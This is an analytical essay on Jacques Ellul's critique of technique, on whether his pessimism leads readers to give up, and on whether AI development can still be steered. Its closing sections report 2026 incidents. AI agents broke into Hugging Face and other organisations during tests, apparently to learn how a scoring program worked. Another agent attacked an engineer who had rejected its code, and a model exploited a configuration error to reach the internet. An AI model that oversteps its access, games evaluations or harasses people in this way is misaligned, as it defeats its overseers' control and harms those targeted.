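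Ellul returned to the idea two decades later in *Autopsy of Revolution*. He observes that revolts, coups and civil wars are a normal part of history, but that what rebels thought they were doing has changed. Early rebels usually resisted the course of events, for example by trying to stop a new tax or recover an old right. Later revolutionaries, above all those who followed Marx, believed that history was moving in their direction, and so they helped along what was already happening, including the growth of the state. If history is now moving towards more technique, a revolution in the same direction will only speed it up, so the necessary revolution has to go against it.

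Schaar illustrates the point with the measures that Marx and Engels demanded in 1848. Industrial countries have since adopted most of them, including a graduated income tax and free schooling. Hardly anyone would say that this has brought these countries closer to the society Marx and Engels promised, in which the free development of each person is the condition for the free development of all.

In *The Political Illusion*, Ellul says more about what people could do, in a passage that Schaar quotes at length. He wants them to form many kinds of associations, including artistic, economic and Christian ones, that are independent of the state and can refuse its pressures, its controls "and even its gifts". The gifts may be the hardest to refuse. A theatre company that lives on a city grant will probably start to choose its plays with the grants committee in mind. Ellul wants these groups to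 become as solid as the state, so that people have an alternative to it. He does not ask them to capture the state or negotiate with it.

He would not promise that this could be done. "I have never said that it is possible," he writes, and claims only that people have no other way to escape the political illusion. In *Anarchy and Christianity* he likewise calls the struggle for an anarchist society essential but says that nobody will ever achieve one. He recommends conscientious objection to all of society's demands, not only to military service. Someone could refuse to fill in an intrusive form, or to buy what everyone else is buying. Most of Ellul's advice is like this, and it is consistent with his refusal to offer solutions because he recommends actions without claiming that they will solve the problem.

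### A programme with a deadline

Ellul went much further in 1982 with *Changer de révolution* ("Changing Revolutions"), a book about the proletariat, the class of people who own nothing but their labour. Editora Rocco, the publisher of the Brazilian translation, *Mudar de revolução* (1982), summarises its argument. Marx had blamed capitalism for the proletariat, but Ellul thought that industrial society produces one under any regime. The Soviet Union, China and the developing countries had therefore enlarged the proletariat while claiming to abolish it. He argued that computers had now made a more radical revolution possible, in which people could free themselves with the technology that had enslaved them.

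Ellul's programme had five parts. The rich countries would use much of their industry to meet the needs of the Third World and ask for nothing in return. They would choose non-power, and give up military force and the centralised state. They would break up large institutions and encourage diversity in every field. They would cut work drastically, perhaps to two hours a day. They would abolish wages and share out each year's product among all citizens.

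Small computers mattered because they could help achieve the last three of these aims. A large firm needs a head office partly to keep track of its branches. If every workshop has a cheap computer, the workshops can exchange orders and accounts directly and may not need the head office. Automation also lets fewer people produce the same goods. Under the wage system, the people it replaces lose their incomes, but if everyone receives a share of the product whether or not they have a job, it gives everyone free time.

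But a head office can also use computers to watch its branches more closely, and an owner can use automation to dismiss half his workers and keep the savings. Ellul knew this and did not expect the machines to bring about the revolution by themselves. In his 1986 foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul (1988) restates the conditions. A "revolutionary socialism of liberty" had to come to power, drawing on the nineteenth-century anarchists Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Mikhail Bakunin and on the contemporary philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who wanted workers to run their own enterprises. It had to overturn the way society pays people and distributes goods while the technology was still new. He had thought there were perhaps only months to do this, and at most a few years.

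These conditions fit badly with much of what Ellul had written before. In *Autopsy of Revolution* he argued that a party that seeks power has to copy its enemies' methods. He now needed a movement that would take power and then give most of it away. He did not explain how such a movement could win in a few years without propaganda and discipline, or why its leaders would keep their word afterwards.

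Two French writers, Albert Bressand and Catherine Distler, cited the book as evidence that Ellul had softened towards technology. He replied in the same foreword that they had ignored half his argument, since he had said only that some techniques could do good if society changed at the same time. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that he had become an enthusiast. But he had still described a way out from inside the technological system, using one of its own products, which he could not have done if he believed that escape from within was impossible.

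### Too late

By 1986 he believed the opportunity had gone. "It is now too late to change the course of technique," he writes in the foreword, and he calls this a decisive loss in human history. He says he had wanted to be a watchman since 1954, a role nobody had given him, and that no one had listened.

*The Technological Bluff* documents how France took up the computer. The telephone company gave away Minitel terminals, small screens that connected to the telephone network, and planned to withdraw the printed directory so that people would have to use them. The government promised a large parliamentary debate in 1982, but Ellul says no real debate took place. By January 1986 there were 120,000 computers in schools and colleges, and more than 110,000 teachers had volunteered for training. Officials justified all this by saying children had to be ready for the society of the future. France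 had acquired the machines without any of the changes in pay, working hours or government that Ellul had wanted to accompany them.

Ellul had a case, then, for saying that France had missed the political opportunity, but less of a case for saying that it would not return, because he had found computing so hard to predict. He admits in the same book that in 1977 he had wrongly expected computers to level off once they were fast enough. He had also abandoned two hundred pages of a study of computing because the field moved faster than he could write.

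His pessimism about 1986 still does not amount to fatalism. If people could have changed the course of technique in 1982, the outcome depended on what they did that year. But this offers little comfort to readers who come after the deadline, because on Ellul's account they can no longer change the direction of technique at all.

Ellul is slightly more hopeful at the end of the book. He asks whether people are trapped inside the system and first answers that they are "radically determined", at least if they imagine that they can master the machinery and plan everything. He then takes this back three times with the words "not really". The system keeps growing, and all the growth he knows of has ended in imbalance and rupture. The bluff, his term for exaggerated talk about what technology can do, contradicts itself and covers gaps without filling them. And people may find "little cracks of freedom"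 in the system and settle in them, if they know how little room they have and do not rely on high position, machines or politics.

Ellul expects the contradictions to bring enormous disorder, even without a nuclear war, and he says people must limit the harm it does. To do so, they must be ready to expose the system's fracture lines and must recognise that everything depends on the qualities of individuals. The closing pages are consistent with the foreword if he means that people cannot redirect technique but can still prepare for its failures and live freely where it has not taken over. Suppose a town comes to run its water supply entirely by computer. A retired engineer who can't stop this can still point out that nobody else remembers how to work the valves by hand, and can teach a few neighbours to do it so that they can run the supply if the computers fail.

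Ellul's own account of inevitability is a problem for his method. In the book, he denies that a computerised society is inevitable, and says it becomes so because people believe it is and are trained in ways that leave them unable to live in any other kind of society. But in the foreword he tells readers that it is too late. If belief in inevitability helps to bring a thing about, readers who believe him will help to bring about what he feared. He had told Menninger that a picture of deadlock would rouse people, but his argument here gives a strong reason to think that it can also make them give in.

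### What Ellul did himself

Ellul acted without waiting for a programme. He told Gill that during the German occupation he found false papers for people in danger, especially Jews, and organised local groups that served as links with the maquis guerrillas. This was the clearest success of his public life. In 2001 Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, recognised him as one of the Righteous Among the Nations, non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews. In the countryside he also met Protestant farmers who had stopped worshipping together. Schaar reports that he found them an abandoned church and encouraged them to meet again.

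After the liberation, Ellul was in charge of public works and commerce in Bordeaux, and he learned in that post how little politicians could do. From 1958 until about 1976 he worked with young offenders through a Prevention Club in the city. He got to know troubled young people and tried to teach officials and the public about the social causes of delinquency and drug abuse. He wanted the young people to keep rejecting society in a way that did not destroy them, rather than simply fit in. He told Gill about a youth worker there who spent his eight paid hours doing a job and then stayed on because he loved the young people. Ellul considered this a calling from God. Nobody seems to have measured how the young people fared. In 1972 the French state gave such clubs official status, which brought them security and rules. By the standard of *The Political Illusion*, independent groups ought to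 be able to refuse such benefits from the state.

In the 1970s Ellul joined his friend Bernard Charbonneau in a campaign to protect the coast of Aquitaine, the region around Bordeaux, from a state plan for mass tourism. Schaar adds that Ellul also opposed nuclear power there. Ellul enjoyed the fight because it let him attack "the three things I despise the most: technology, bureaucracy, and capitalism". The results were mixed at best. The planners never completed their canal between the coastal lakes, and long stretches of forest and beach still separate the resorts. But the official plan had already set aside natural areas, so it is hard to say how much the campaigners saved. They lost the fight against nuclear power, and Électricité de France started up four reactors at Blayais, north of Bordeaux, between 1981 and 1983.

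Church reform disappointed him most. He took part in the national synod of the Reformed Church for thirty years and sat on its national council for twenty, and he told Gill that he always came home from the meetings very unhappy. His efforts for the church had "not worked out very well", he said, because it had never become a community. He found some community in a local group of fifteen or twenty people who studied the Bible together, and he said they often taught him even when he was the leader. At the university he similarly built up a kind of parallel institution, in which students and teachers met in small groups and spent weeks in the country reading and doing practical work.

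By his own account, Ellul did best where he knew people by name and worst where he worked through committees. This fits his theory, but many people have the same experience with committees, and the judgement of success or failure is mostly his own. Vanderburg says that Ellul summed up his life's work as "Think globally and act locally" and used action to test his ideas. He interpreted events as best he could, acted on that interpretation, and reconsidered it if events went against him. Working this way requires a belief that different actions can have different results.

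### Whether the refusal was consistent

Ellul did not consistently refuse to propose reforms. *Changer de révolution* contains a five-part plan with a deadline. Even *The Technological Bluff*, written after he had declared the opportunity lost, has a footnote on how to get rid of professional politicians. He proposes that nobody should be able to win re-election more than once, and that anyone who has served four terms should be barred from standing again. He says this could "simply and assuredly" achieve true democracy, although he had spent much of *The Political Illusion* arguing that constitutional reforms do not achieve it.

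He was more consistent about what he asked of individuals. He did not tell the Protestant bankers how to run their banks or the students what to think of Marx. When Gill asked him about a new group of Christian stockbrokers in Paris, he said it would be very difficult to tell them that a Christian should not do such work. He also rarely claimed that his recommendations would succeed, which is partly why the footnote is striking.

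Ellul could have kept to this narrower rule and still described the options more fully than he did. Doing so would have been consistent with his argument about ready-made solutions and with his respect for the reader's decision. It would have conflicted with his view that people act only when they face a deadlock, but that is the weakest of his reasons, and he ignored it in 1982 when he thought he saw an opening.

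## Whether Ellul's work leads readers to give up

Ellul expected readers who saw a deadlock to look for a way out, but many of his critics have expected them to give up. Showing that his theory is or isn't determinist can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how his books affect readers. Suppose a driving instructor tells a class that a third of them will pass at the first attempt if they practise every day. One pupil books extra lessons and another cancels her test. Readers may likewise feel discouraged by a theory that leaves them free to act, or become angry enough to try after reading one that denies they are free.

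### What the critics complained of

Defending Ellul in 2014, Samuel Matlack, the managing editor of The New Atlantis, conceded that his argument at times "reaches a low register of angsty fatalism". He thought this made Ellul hard to bear for readers who are grateful for modern science, but that it would be a mistake to dismiss him for it, partly because *The Technological Society* dates from the early 1950s, when the memory of war was fresh and the atomic bomb was new.

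The American historian Theodore Roszak was harsher. In a footnote in *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), he calls *The Technological Society* an "outrageously pessimistic book". In the same sentence, he praises it as the most comprehensive attempt so far to depict what he calls the technocracy, a society run by experts in the name of efficiency. Brian Connell, in an essay on Ellul's view of history and Scripture, writes that Roszak considered Ellul's the best theoretical statement on technology.

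Roszak accepted much of Ellul's analysis, though he found it gloomy. He compares the technocracy to a "capacious sponge" that soaks up discontent, and he lists protest among the things it comes to manage. This is close to Ellul's claim that the technological system absorbs resistance. Believing this did not make Roszak give up. He went on to argue that young dissenters were working out the vision that an endangered civilization needed.

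Some reviewers came closer to a charge of paralysis. In a 1965 review quoted in *Technique and Control*, the historian of science Rupert Hall called Ellul a prophet of disaster who offered no plausible way to avoid it. Hall wrote that great scientists, most creative artists and all great social reformers had faith in humanity. Ellul seemed to lack it, and his analysis left him "with no basis for rational optimism". The American historian Christopher Lasch complained in 1970 of the book's bleakness. A reviewer quoted by The New Atlantis objected in 1971 to Ellul's "tireless insistence that there can be no hope for man to escape". That is unfair to the 1964 foreword, in which Ellul says that a general awakening could change the course of society, but the reviewer had presumably read the book with some care and still came away with this impression.

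These are complaints about the book's mood and conclusions. To show that it leads readers to give up, a critic would also have to show that they come to believe their actions make no difference, and that they then stop acting. Hall's remark about reformers suggests how the argument might go, since someone who has lost faith in humanity is unlikely to spend years trying to improve prisons. But Hall accused Ellul himself of lacking this faith, and Ellul had already worked with young offenders for years when Hall's review appeared.

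### Provocation

Gill answers the critics by proposing that Ellul be judged as a prophet rather than a teacher. In his account, a teacher sets out established doctrine in order, while a prophet tells people what they need to know and do at a particular moment. Gill admits that some readers will find Ellul inadequate, infuriating or incomprehensible as a teacher, but argues that as a prophet he can overstate his case and still succeed if his hearers respond. Ellul described his purpose similarly when he told David Menninger that he wanted to provoke his readers to reflect and so oblige them to choose a course of action.

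In the biblical story of Jonah, on which Ellul wrote a short book, an unconditional forecast of disaster moves a whole city to act. Jonah walks into Nineveh and announces that the city will fall in forty days, without mentioning any condition or remedy. The people fast and give up their violence, and God spares them, so their actions make the forecast false. But when the king of Nineveh decrees the fast, he says that God may yet relent. He acts because he thinks the forecast might not be final, although Jonah has given him no reason to think so.

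If we are to judge Ellul by his hearers' response, we need to know how they responded. Gill offers evidence that Ellul provoked comment in sociology, law, political science and theology, and among Marxists, humanists and several kinds of Christian. He concedes that Ellul had little direct effect on the general public. Provoking comment is a modest achievement for a prophet, since people can comment on a call to action without acting on it. Gill explains Ellul's aims well but doesn't show that Ellul achieved them.

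In a review of *The Ethics of Freedom* for Christianity Today, Gill says that Ellul's books first take "everything away" from readers, including their political hopes, and leave them no way out. Gill thinks this makes activists stop and look at the world more carefully. In his view, Ellul then gives everything back to readers who stay with the books, in the form of hope and freedom, and sends them "back into the fray".

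Gill's description depends on the reader reaching the second stage. *The Ethics of Freedom* is 517 pages long, and by Gill's count Ellul discusses freedom for 368 of them before he reaches its concrete implications. The book also didn't appear in English until 1976, twelve years after *The Technological Society*. Someone who read the earlier book in 1964 and then stopped had everything taken away before Ellul gave anything back, and may have been worse off than before. If Gill is right about how the books work, the critics may also be right about people who read only one of them.

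### The uses of despair

Matlack returned to Ellul in 2022 with a defense of despair, *How Tech Despair Can Set You Free*, in The New Atlantis. He illustrates technique with the journalist Michael Pollan's account of how the American food supply failed in the spring and summer of 2020. One farmer sold his eggs in liquid form for omelettes in school cafeterias. When the schools closed, he had no equipment to grade and pack eggs for shops, so he killed thousands of hens while supermarkets were running short of eggs. Matlack thinks Ellul helps readers see the same logic in schools, factories and the care of the old, and that seeing it everywhere first causes an anxiety close to despair.

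Matlack calls this an "existentialist therapy" and explains it through Kierkegaard. Kierkegaard thought that everyone suffers from a despair they mostly fail to notice, and that they recover only by facing it fully and coming to rest in God. Most social critics assume that the right analysis followed by the right reforms will produce a better future. People who assume this have a reason to stop when the reforms fail. The reader Matlack describes has already given up that assumption, and so can do what is worth doing now without a plan for the future. For example, a woman might teach her grandson to mend clothes without expecting to reform the clothing industry, and keep teaching him after the last local tailor has closed.

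Matlack says readers of Ellul's books can never quite lose the feeling that what Ellul calls a probability is a virtual certainty. He also thinks Ellul failed to show what hopeful living looks like, partly because Ellul worried that readers would turn his examples into programmes.

Matlack also disagrees with Gill about whether Ellul exaggerated. Gill thinks he did so to provoke a response, while Matlack says Ellul was neither a polemicist nor a poet and was not exaggerating for effect. Readers who learn that Ellul deliberately overstated the danger may ignore his later warnings. Believing that he meant every word removes that excuse, but gives them more to despair about.

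Matlack's evidence that despair can lead to action is Ellul's own life, especially the false papers he supplied during the German occupation. But Ellul did this a decade before *La Technique* came out, so it is evidence about Ellul rather than about the book's effect on readers. Matlack's comparison with Kierkegaard also raises a problem, because Kierkegaard's cure ends in God, and Matlack himself says that Ellul's account of hope is in his theology and not in his books on technique. An unbeliever who reads those books as therapy is likely to go through the despair without reaching what is supposed to follow it. Some will act anyway, as many unbelievers do in bad times, but they will need a reason that Matlack doesn't give.

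### The Honduran mayor

In the Ellul Forum, Mark Baker describes the experience of a friend, under the pseudonym Eduardo, with Ellul's books over more than thirty years. They met in the early 1980s in Tegucigalpa, Honduras, where Baker taught high school and Eduardo studied chemical engineering. They read several of Ellul's books together, including *The Political Illusion*. Baker concluded that they should stay out of politics, though he admits this was easy for someone with no realistic prospect of office. Eduardo, who came from a political family, took the warning seriously but went into politics anyway, hoping that what he had learned would make him a different kind of politician.

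Ellul's work didn't lead Eduardo to give up. In 1985 he worked on his uncle's campaign for president, and afterwards he confessed to Baker on a cassette that he had started to think only about power. Four years later he ran for mayor of a large city and won by a margin of three to one. He helped poor people get land and started projects that the residents carried out themselves. By his own account, he also came to love moving a crowd and used good aims to justify doubtful methods. The elders of his party complained when he paved a road in an area where most people supported the other side. He says they plotted to remove him. He was jailed on a charge of misusing public money, but the case eventually established his innocence. When he and Baker met by chance more than ten years later, he told Baker privately, "Ellul was right!"

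Eduardo read the warning, ignored it, suffered more or less what it described, and concluded that it was true, but he did not withdraw from public life. He told Baker that Ellul "is not calling for inactivity" and that Christians have to work for change in the hope that God is also at work. Eduardo keeps a plaque behind his desk with Isaiah's words about freeing the oppressed. For some years he ran a factory that made plastic bottles, and he asked the owner to share the earnings from extra output with the 120 workers. The owner refused. The workers then proposed a fund, with matching money from the company, that would lend to anyone in an emergency. They began to cooperate more, and output rose. After about eighteen months the owner granted the bonus Eduardo had first asked for, mainly because his higher profits meant a much larger tax bill.

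Two details in Baker's account favour the critics. Eduardo now warns his friends against running for office, usually without success. One of them, a surgeon, decided to run after a girl died on his operating table because she had eaten a poisoned banana from a rubbish dump. Eduardo tried to talk him out of it, but the surgeon ran anyway, and Eduardo says that other politicians destroyed him. The warning may have been wise, but if the surgeon had listened, Honduras would have had one fewer person trying to do something about hunger, and Ellul would have been partly responsible.

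Baker realised, when he read Ellul's meditation on uselessness, that in much of his reading, including of Ellul, he had been trying to work out in advance which actions would fail so that he could avoid them. This habit is a mild case of what the critics fear. Ellul says in the meditation that people may call their work useless only after they have done it. Reading Ellul seems to have encouraged Baker's habit and then helped him break it.

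### What a few readers can show

Other readers acted too. Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic, said that discovering Ellul's idea of technique in the 1960s helped him identify the point at which schools, transport and medicine begin to absorb the people they are meant to serve. Illich then wrote *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), which the philosopher Carl Mitcham describes in the Ellul Forum as an effort to point towards possible political reforms. The New Atlantis reports that Mitcham also credits political activists with part of the book's success in America. They found it useful during the Vietnam War for attacking the belief that the United States was an exception among nations.

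These cases show that Ellul's work doesn't lead every reader to give up, but they can't show how often it does, because readers who act are much easier to find. Illich wrote books and Eduardo ran a city, while a student who finished *The Technological Society* and decided that nothing was worth attempting would have left no record of it. It is also hard to know what the readers who acted would have done without Ellul. Eduardo already wanted justice for the poor and knew politicians, so he might have run for mayor even if he had never read *The Political Illusion*.

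### A reader of half the books

Theodore Kaczynski did not give up after reading Ellul. *The Skeleton Key* presents him as its main example of someone who read only part of Ellul's work, since he owned none of the theological books. Kaczynski was an agnostic who wanted nothing to do with organised religion. He corresponded briefly with Ellul, so he had more opportunity than most readers to discover the theology.

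In 1998 Kaczynski recalled that *The Technological Society* had delighted him because Ellul was "saying what I have already been thinking". This suggests that he went to the book for confirmation, and that he skipped the theology because it wouldn't have given him any. He seems to have held his conviction before he read Ellul, though Ellul supplied some of his vocabulary, which the FBI recognised in his letters to newspapers.

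His case shows that a person can know Ellul's sociology well and take nothing from his account of hope. The theological books might not have changed him, since he would have had to believe them. His case also doesn't show that reading only the sociology makes people violent, since a great many people have done so and harmed nobody.

### Experiments on gloom and inevitability

Most of the evidence about larger numbers of people comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a deliberately gloomy message about the consequences of climate change. They then measured people's beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. The task was to pick out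 certain numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

The gloomy message increased sharing by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven interventions made people work harder at the tedious task, and several, including the gloomy message, made them do less. This is partly what the critics would predict, since frightened people shared the message but did less of the work. But some messages that were not gloomy also reduced the work, perhaps because people had already spent time and attention on them. The gloomy message was also pessimistic rather than fatalist, since it described a disaster without telling people that they could do nothing about it.

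In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and Keith Smith studied fatalism more directly. Using surveys from several countries, they found that people who thought climate change could not be stopped were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to deal with it. This is consistent with fatalism making people passive, but we cannot tell from a survey which came first. Someone who hasn't insulated their loft, for example, may find it comforting to believe that insulation wouldn't help.

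Experiments on free will bear more directly on the charge of determinism. In a typical one, people read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and researchers then observe whether they cheat or refuse to help somebody. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023) combined 145 such experiments, most of them unpublished. The passages weakened belief in free will by a little under a third of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the researchers found little evidence that the passages changed how people behaved shortly afterwards.

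Whether readers give up may depend more on how certain an outcome seems than on how gloomy it is. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that lower speed limits in cities would definitely become law, and told others that they probably would but that the vote might still fail. The first group liked the new limits more than people who were told neither, and the second group liked them less. People seem to accept a restriction when it is certain and resent it when they might still prevent it.

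If this applies to Ellul, his two forewords should affect readers differently. In 1964 he called his forecast probable and said that people could prove it wrong, which ought to provoke resistance. In 1986 he wrote that it was too late to change the course of technique, which ought to help readers accept it. Matlack's remark about virtual certainty suggests that many readers think even the 1964 foreword describes a future they can't change. But accepting something as minor as a speed limit is different from giving up on politics.

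There is less evidence about artificial intelligence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, published as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Participants who read headlines saying that AI might cause a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which does not show whether readers gave up. Someone who is very worried about AI may campaign against it or may think it is coming whatever anyone does.

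### A short message and a long book

None of these researchers tested anything much like *The Technological Society*. Their participants read a short text chosen for them and answered questions a few minutes later. Most of Ellul's readers choose to read him, spend weeks on some five hundred pages, and may argue with his ideas for years. In that time they can get used to a bleak idea, find a reply to it, or discover the theological half of his work. But they can also become much more convinced than anyone does by a paragraph on a screen, so the book's effect could be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

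The participants in the climate study also had something definite to do, and they knew that a tree would be planted for each page of numbers they completed. Ellul tells readers of his books on technique that they must find their own way to resist, and gives them few examples. A reader who does nothing after finishing one of these books may be in despair, or may not know where to start.

A university could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign one group of students to read *The Technological Society*, a second to read it with *Hope in Time of Abandonment*, and a third to read an equally long book about medieval trade. A year later, it could ask which students had voted, volunteered, or joined or left an organization. If the first group had done less than the third, that would support the critics. If the second group had not done less than the third, that would also support the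 defenders who blame partial reading. But students who read Ellul for a grade may respond differently from Eduardo, who read him with a friend because they both wanted to change the country.

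## Whether AI development is already beyond steering

Ellul could discourage his readers and still be right about technology. In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, B. W. D. Heystee (2023) of Memorial University in Canada argues that Ellul is right about artificial intelligence. Heystee is arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy humanity, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Both fear that people will lose control of an AI in the future, but Heystee answers that people have already lost control of technology.

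### Out of control, but not rogue

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make paperclips. It is not hostile to its makers, but it is cleverer than they are, and it turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory because nobody set a limit. The Center for AI Safety adds that an AI's goals may drift as its surroundings change, and that an AI may seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

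Heystee calls something out of control when it acts "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is "no obvious possibility" of bringing it back in line with them. From Ellul's six characteristics of modern technique, he concludes that technological society fits this description, because people in it organise nearly everything for efficiency and no longer for ends they have chosen. He tries not to write as if technique had a will, and says it exists only in what people and their machines do.

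Heystee's argument falls a little short of his definition. If Ellul's six characteristics hold, human purposes do not direct technical development. But the definition also requires that development run against people's interests or purposes, and development that nobody directs may still serve both, just as an undammed river may water a valley. The definition's other condition is only that there is no obvious way back, so a society can be out of control in Heystee's sense and still recover.

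He avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy that frustrates what people consciously want. In his view, most people willingly help technological society. Schools and employers teach them to value what technique does well, and those who choose an inefficient life end up at the margins, where they obstruct no one. A doctor whose clinic allows ten minutes for each patient may never feel that a machine is overriding her wishes. She trained in clinics like it, considers a short queue good medicine, and would complain if the scheduling program broke down.

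### Three mistakes

Heystee thinks that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety make three mistakes. One is to expect the danger to come from a single identifiable machine. Bostrom, for example, considers how to confine a superintelligence physically, which makes sense only if there is something to confine. Heystee sees the danger in a whole society's pursuit of efficiency, which can't be switched off, and the engineers who might look for a way to stop it have spent their own careers pursuing efficiency.

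They also assume that people can still redirect AI development to keep the benefits and avoid the dangers. Heystee replies that each technical development is a response to a problem that earlier ones created. In his account, software that recognises images and processes language came from the need to handle the data that earlier techniques produced, not from curiosity or the prospect of profit. He expects calls to pause AI research to have little effect and describes people's ability to limit or direct technical development as "marginal at best".

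His historical parallel, taken from Ellul, is nuclear energy, which he says could not have developed without the bomb. Physicists in Chicago, however, ran the first reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone tested a bomb. They were working for the bomb project, so a follower of Ellul can say that the bomb project paid for the reactor. But Canada went on to design and build its own power reactors and never built a bomb. It is also hard to leave profit out of the history of AI, since investors would hardly supply billions of dollars to clear a backlog of data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year and expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

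Heystee thinks the most important mistake is placing the danger in the future, which implies that people control their machines now. His best point follows from this criticism and concerns Bostrom's proposal that engineers give AI human values. If technological society has already shaped those values, as Ellul believed, an AI that faithfully adopted them would continue the pursuit of efficiency. For instance, a company that trains an assistant on whatever its customers praise may get one that is quick and agreeable, because busy people reward those qualities.

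Heystee says that Bostrom and the Center seem to have a reasonable case that a rogue superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence, and he is willing to defer to them on how likely one is. He only wants to keep such warnings from obscuring the present danger. But after arguing that people can hardly direct technology at all, he ends by saying that they must address this danger urgently, and he doesn't say what they should do.

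Heystee suggests an answer in a footnote. Following Ellul's 1964 foreword, he says that individuals can oppose technique, and that if enough of them do, they may change society's direction in a way nobody can foresee. This view keeps him from fatalism, but it fits badly with his low opinion of calls to pause, since people who oppose a technology usually begin by calling for a halt to it.

His 2023 remark that no machine had yet "defiantly resisted us in a significant way" is already out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* describes the model behind the attack as having gone rogue. Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) had used the word four months earlier for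 smaller incidents, such as an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code.

So Bostrom was right to expect identifiable machines that cause trouble. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. If so, the agents were also behaving as Ellul said technical society does in general, pursuing a measure of success with no regard for anything else.

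### Losing influence without a rogue machine

People could also gradually lose control of their institutions without any machine turning on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, largely because they need people. Employers need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who can refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, those in charge would have much less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and answer to them less.

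Competition drives the process, as it does in the most defensible version of Ellul's argument. A bank that has a person approve every loan will lose business to one whose AI approves them in seconds, and a government that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They also describe something like Ellul's linking of techniques, in which solving one problem creates another elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

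Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who explains better than Ellul did how free individuals can end up moving in a direction none of them chose. In Dafoe's account, anyone can take a less competitive course for a while, but economic and military rivalry limits how long they can stay on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes much the same mechanism as Heystee's paper, but it treats the loss of human influence as a problem to work on. Researchers could measure it, for example by tracking the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for ordinary people's interests.

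They say limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs a company, the more reason the company has to evade it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They say no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but they believe it is "currently possible to intervene".

The word "currently" follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People can strike, vote and refuse orders while employers and governments still need them, but they will lose this leverage as AI replaces them. Heystee gives no comparable reason to act now rather than later. He would probably say that Kulveit and colleagues judge today's institutions too favourably, and that a society which already serves efficiency has little human influence left to lose. But strikes and elections still change what governments do, so his claim that human deliberation is not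 in control today needs more support than he gives it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe assume uninterrupted technological progress. If so, their scenario takes for granted part of what Heystee tries to prove, that nobody will stop or redirect AI development. The companies themselves interrupted development several times in 2026.

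### What the companies did in 2026

Events in the first half of the year supported Ellul's theory. In February Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave up its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was in much the same position as the mill owner who could not afford to shorten the working day alone. In June it said that its model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If the company's own figure is roughly right, each new model helps to produce the next, as we would expect from Ellul's account of self-augmentation, and a laboratory that stopped using AI to build AI would probably fall behind.

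A group of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the same trap in a public statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to control its pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

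These employees are better placed than almost anyone to make the kind of stand Heystee imagines in a footnote. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. His reason suggests how the awareness of many individuals could change the direction of society, which Ellul never explained. Someone who would slow down if others did has little reason to say so alone, but an agreement becomes easier to propose once everybody knows that a thousand colleagues feel the same. However, the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later and did not promise to stop work in the meantime.

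OpenAI's first large pause followed the Hugging Face attack. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, for two weeks the company stopped the part of training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and the next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

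*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development, even if it hurt their growth. Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

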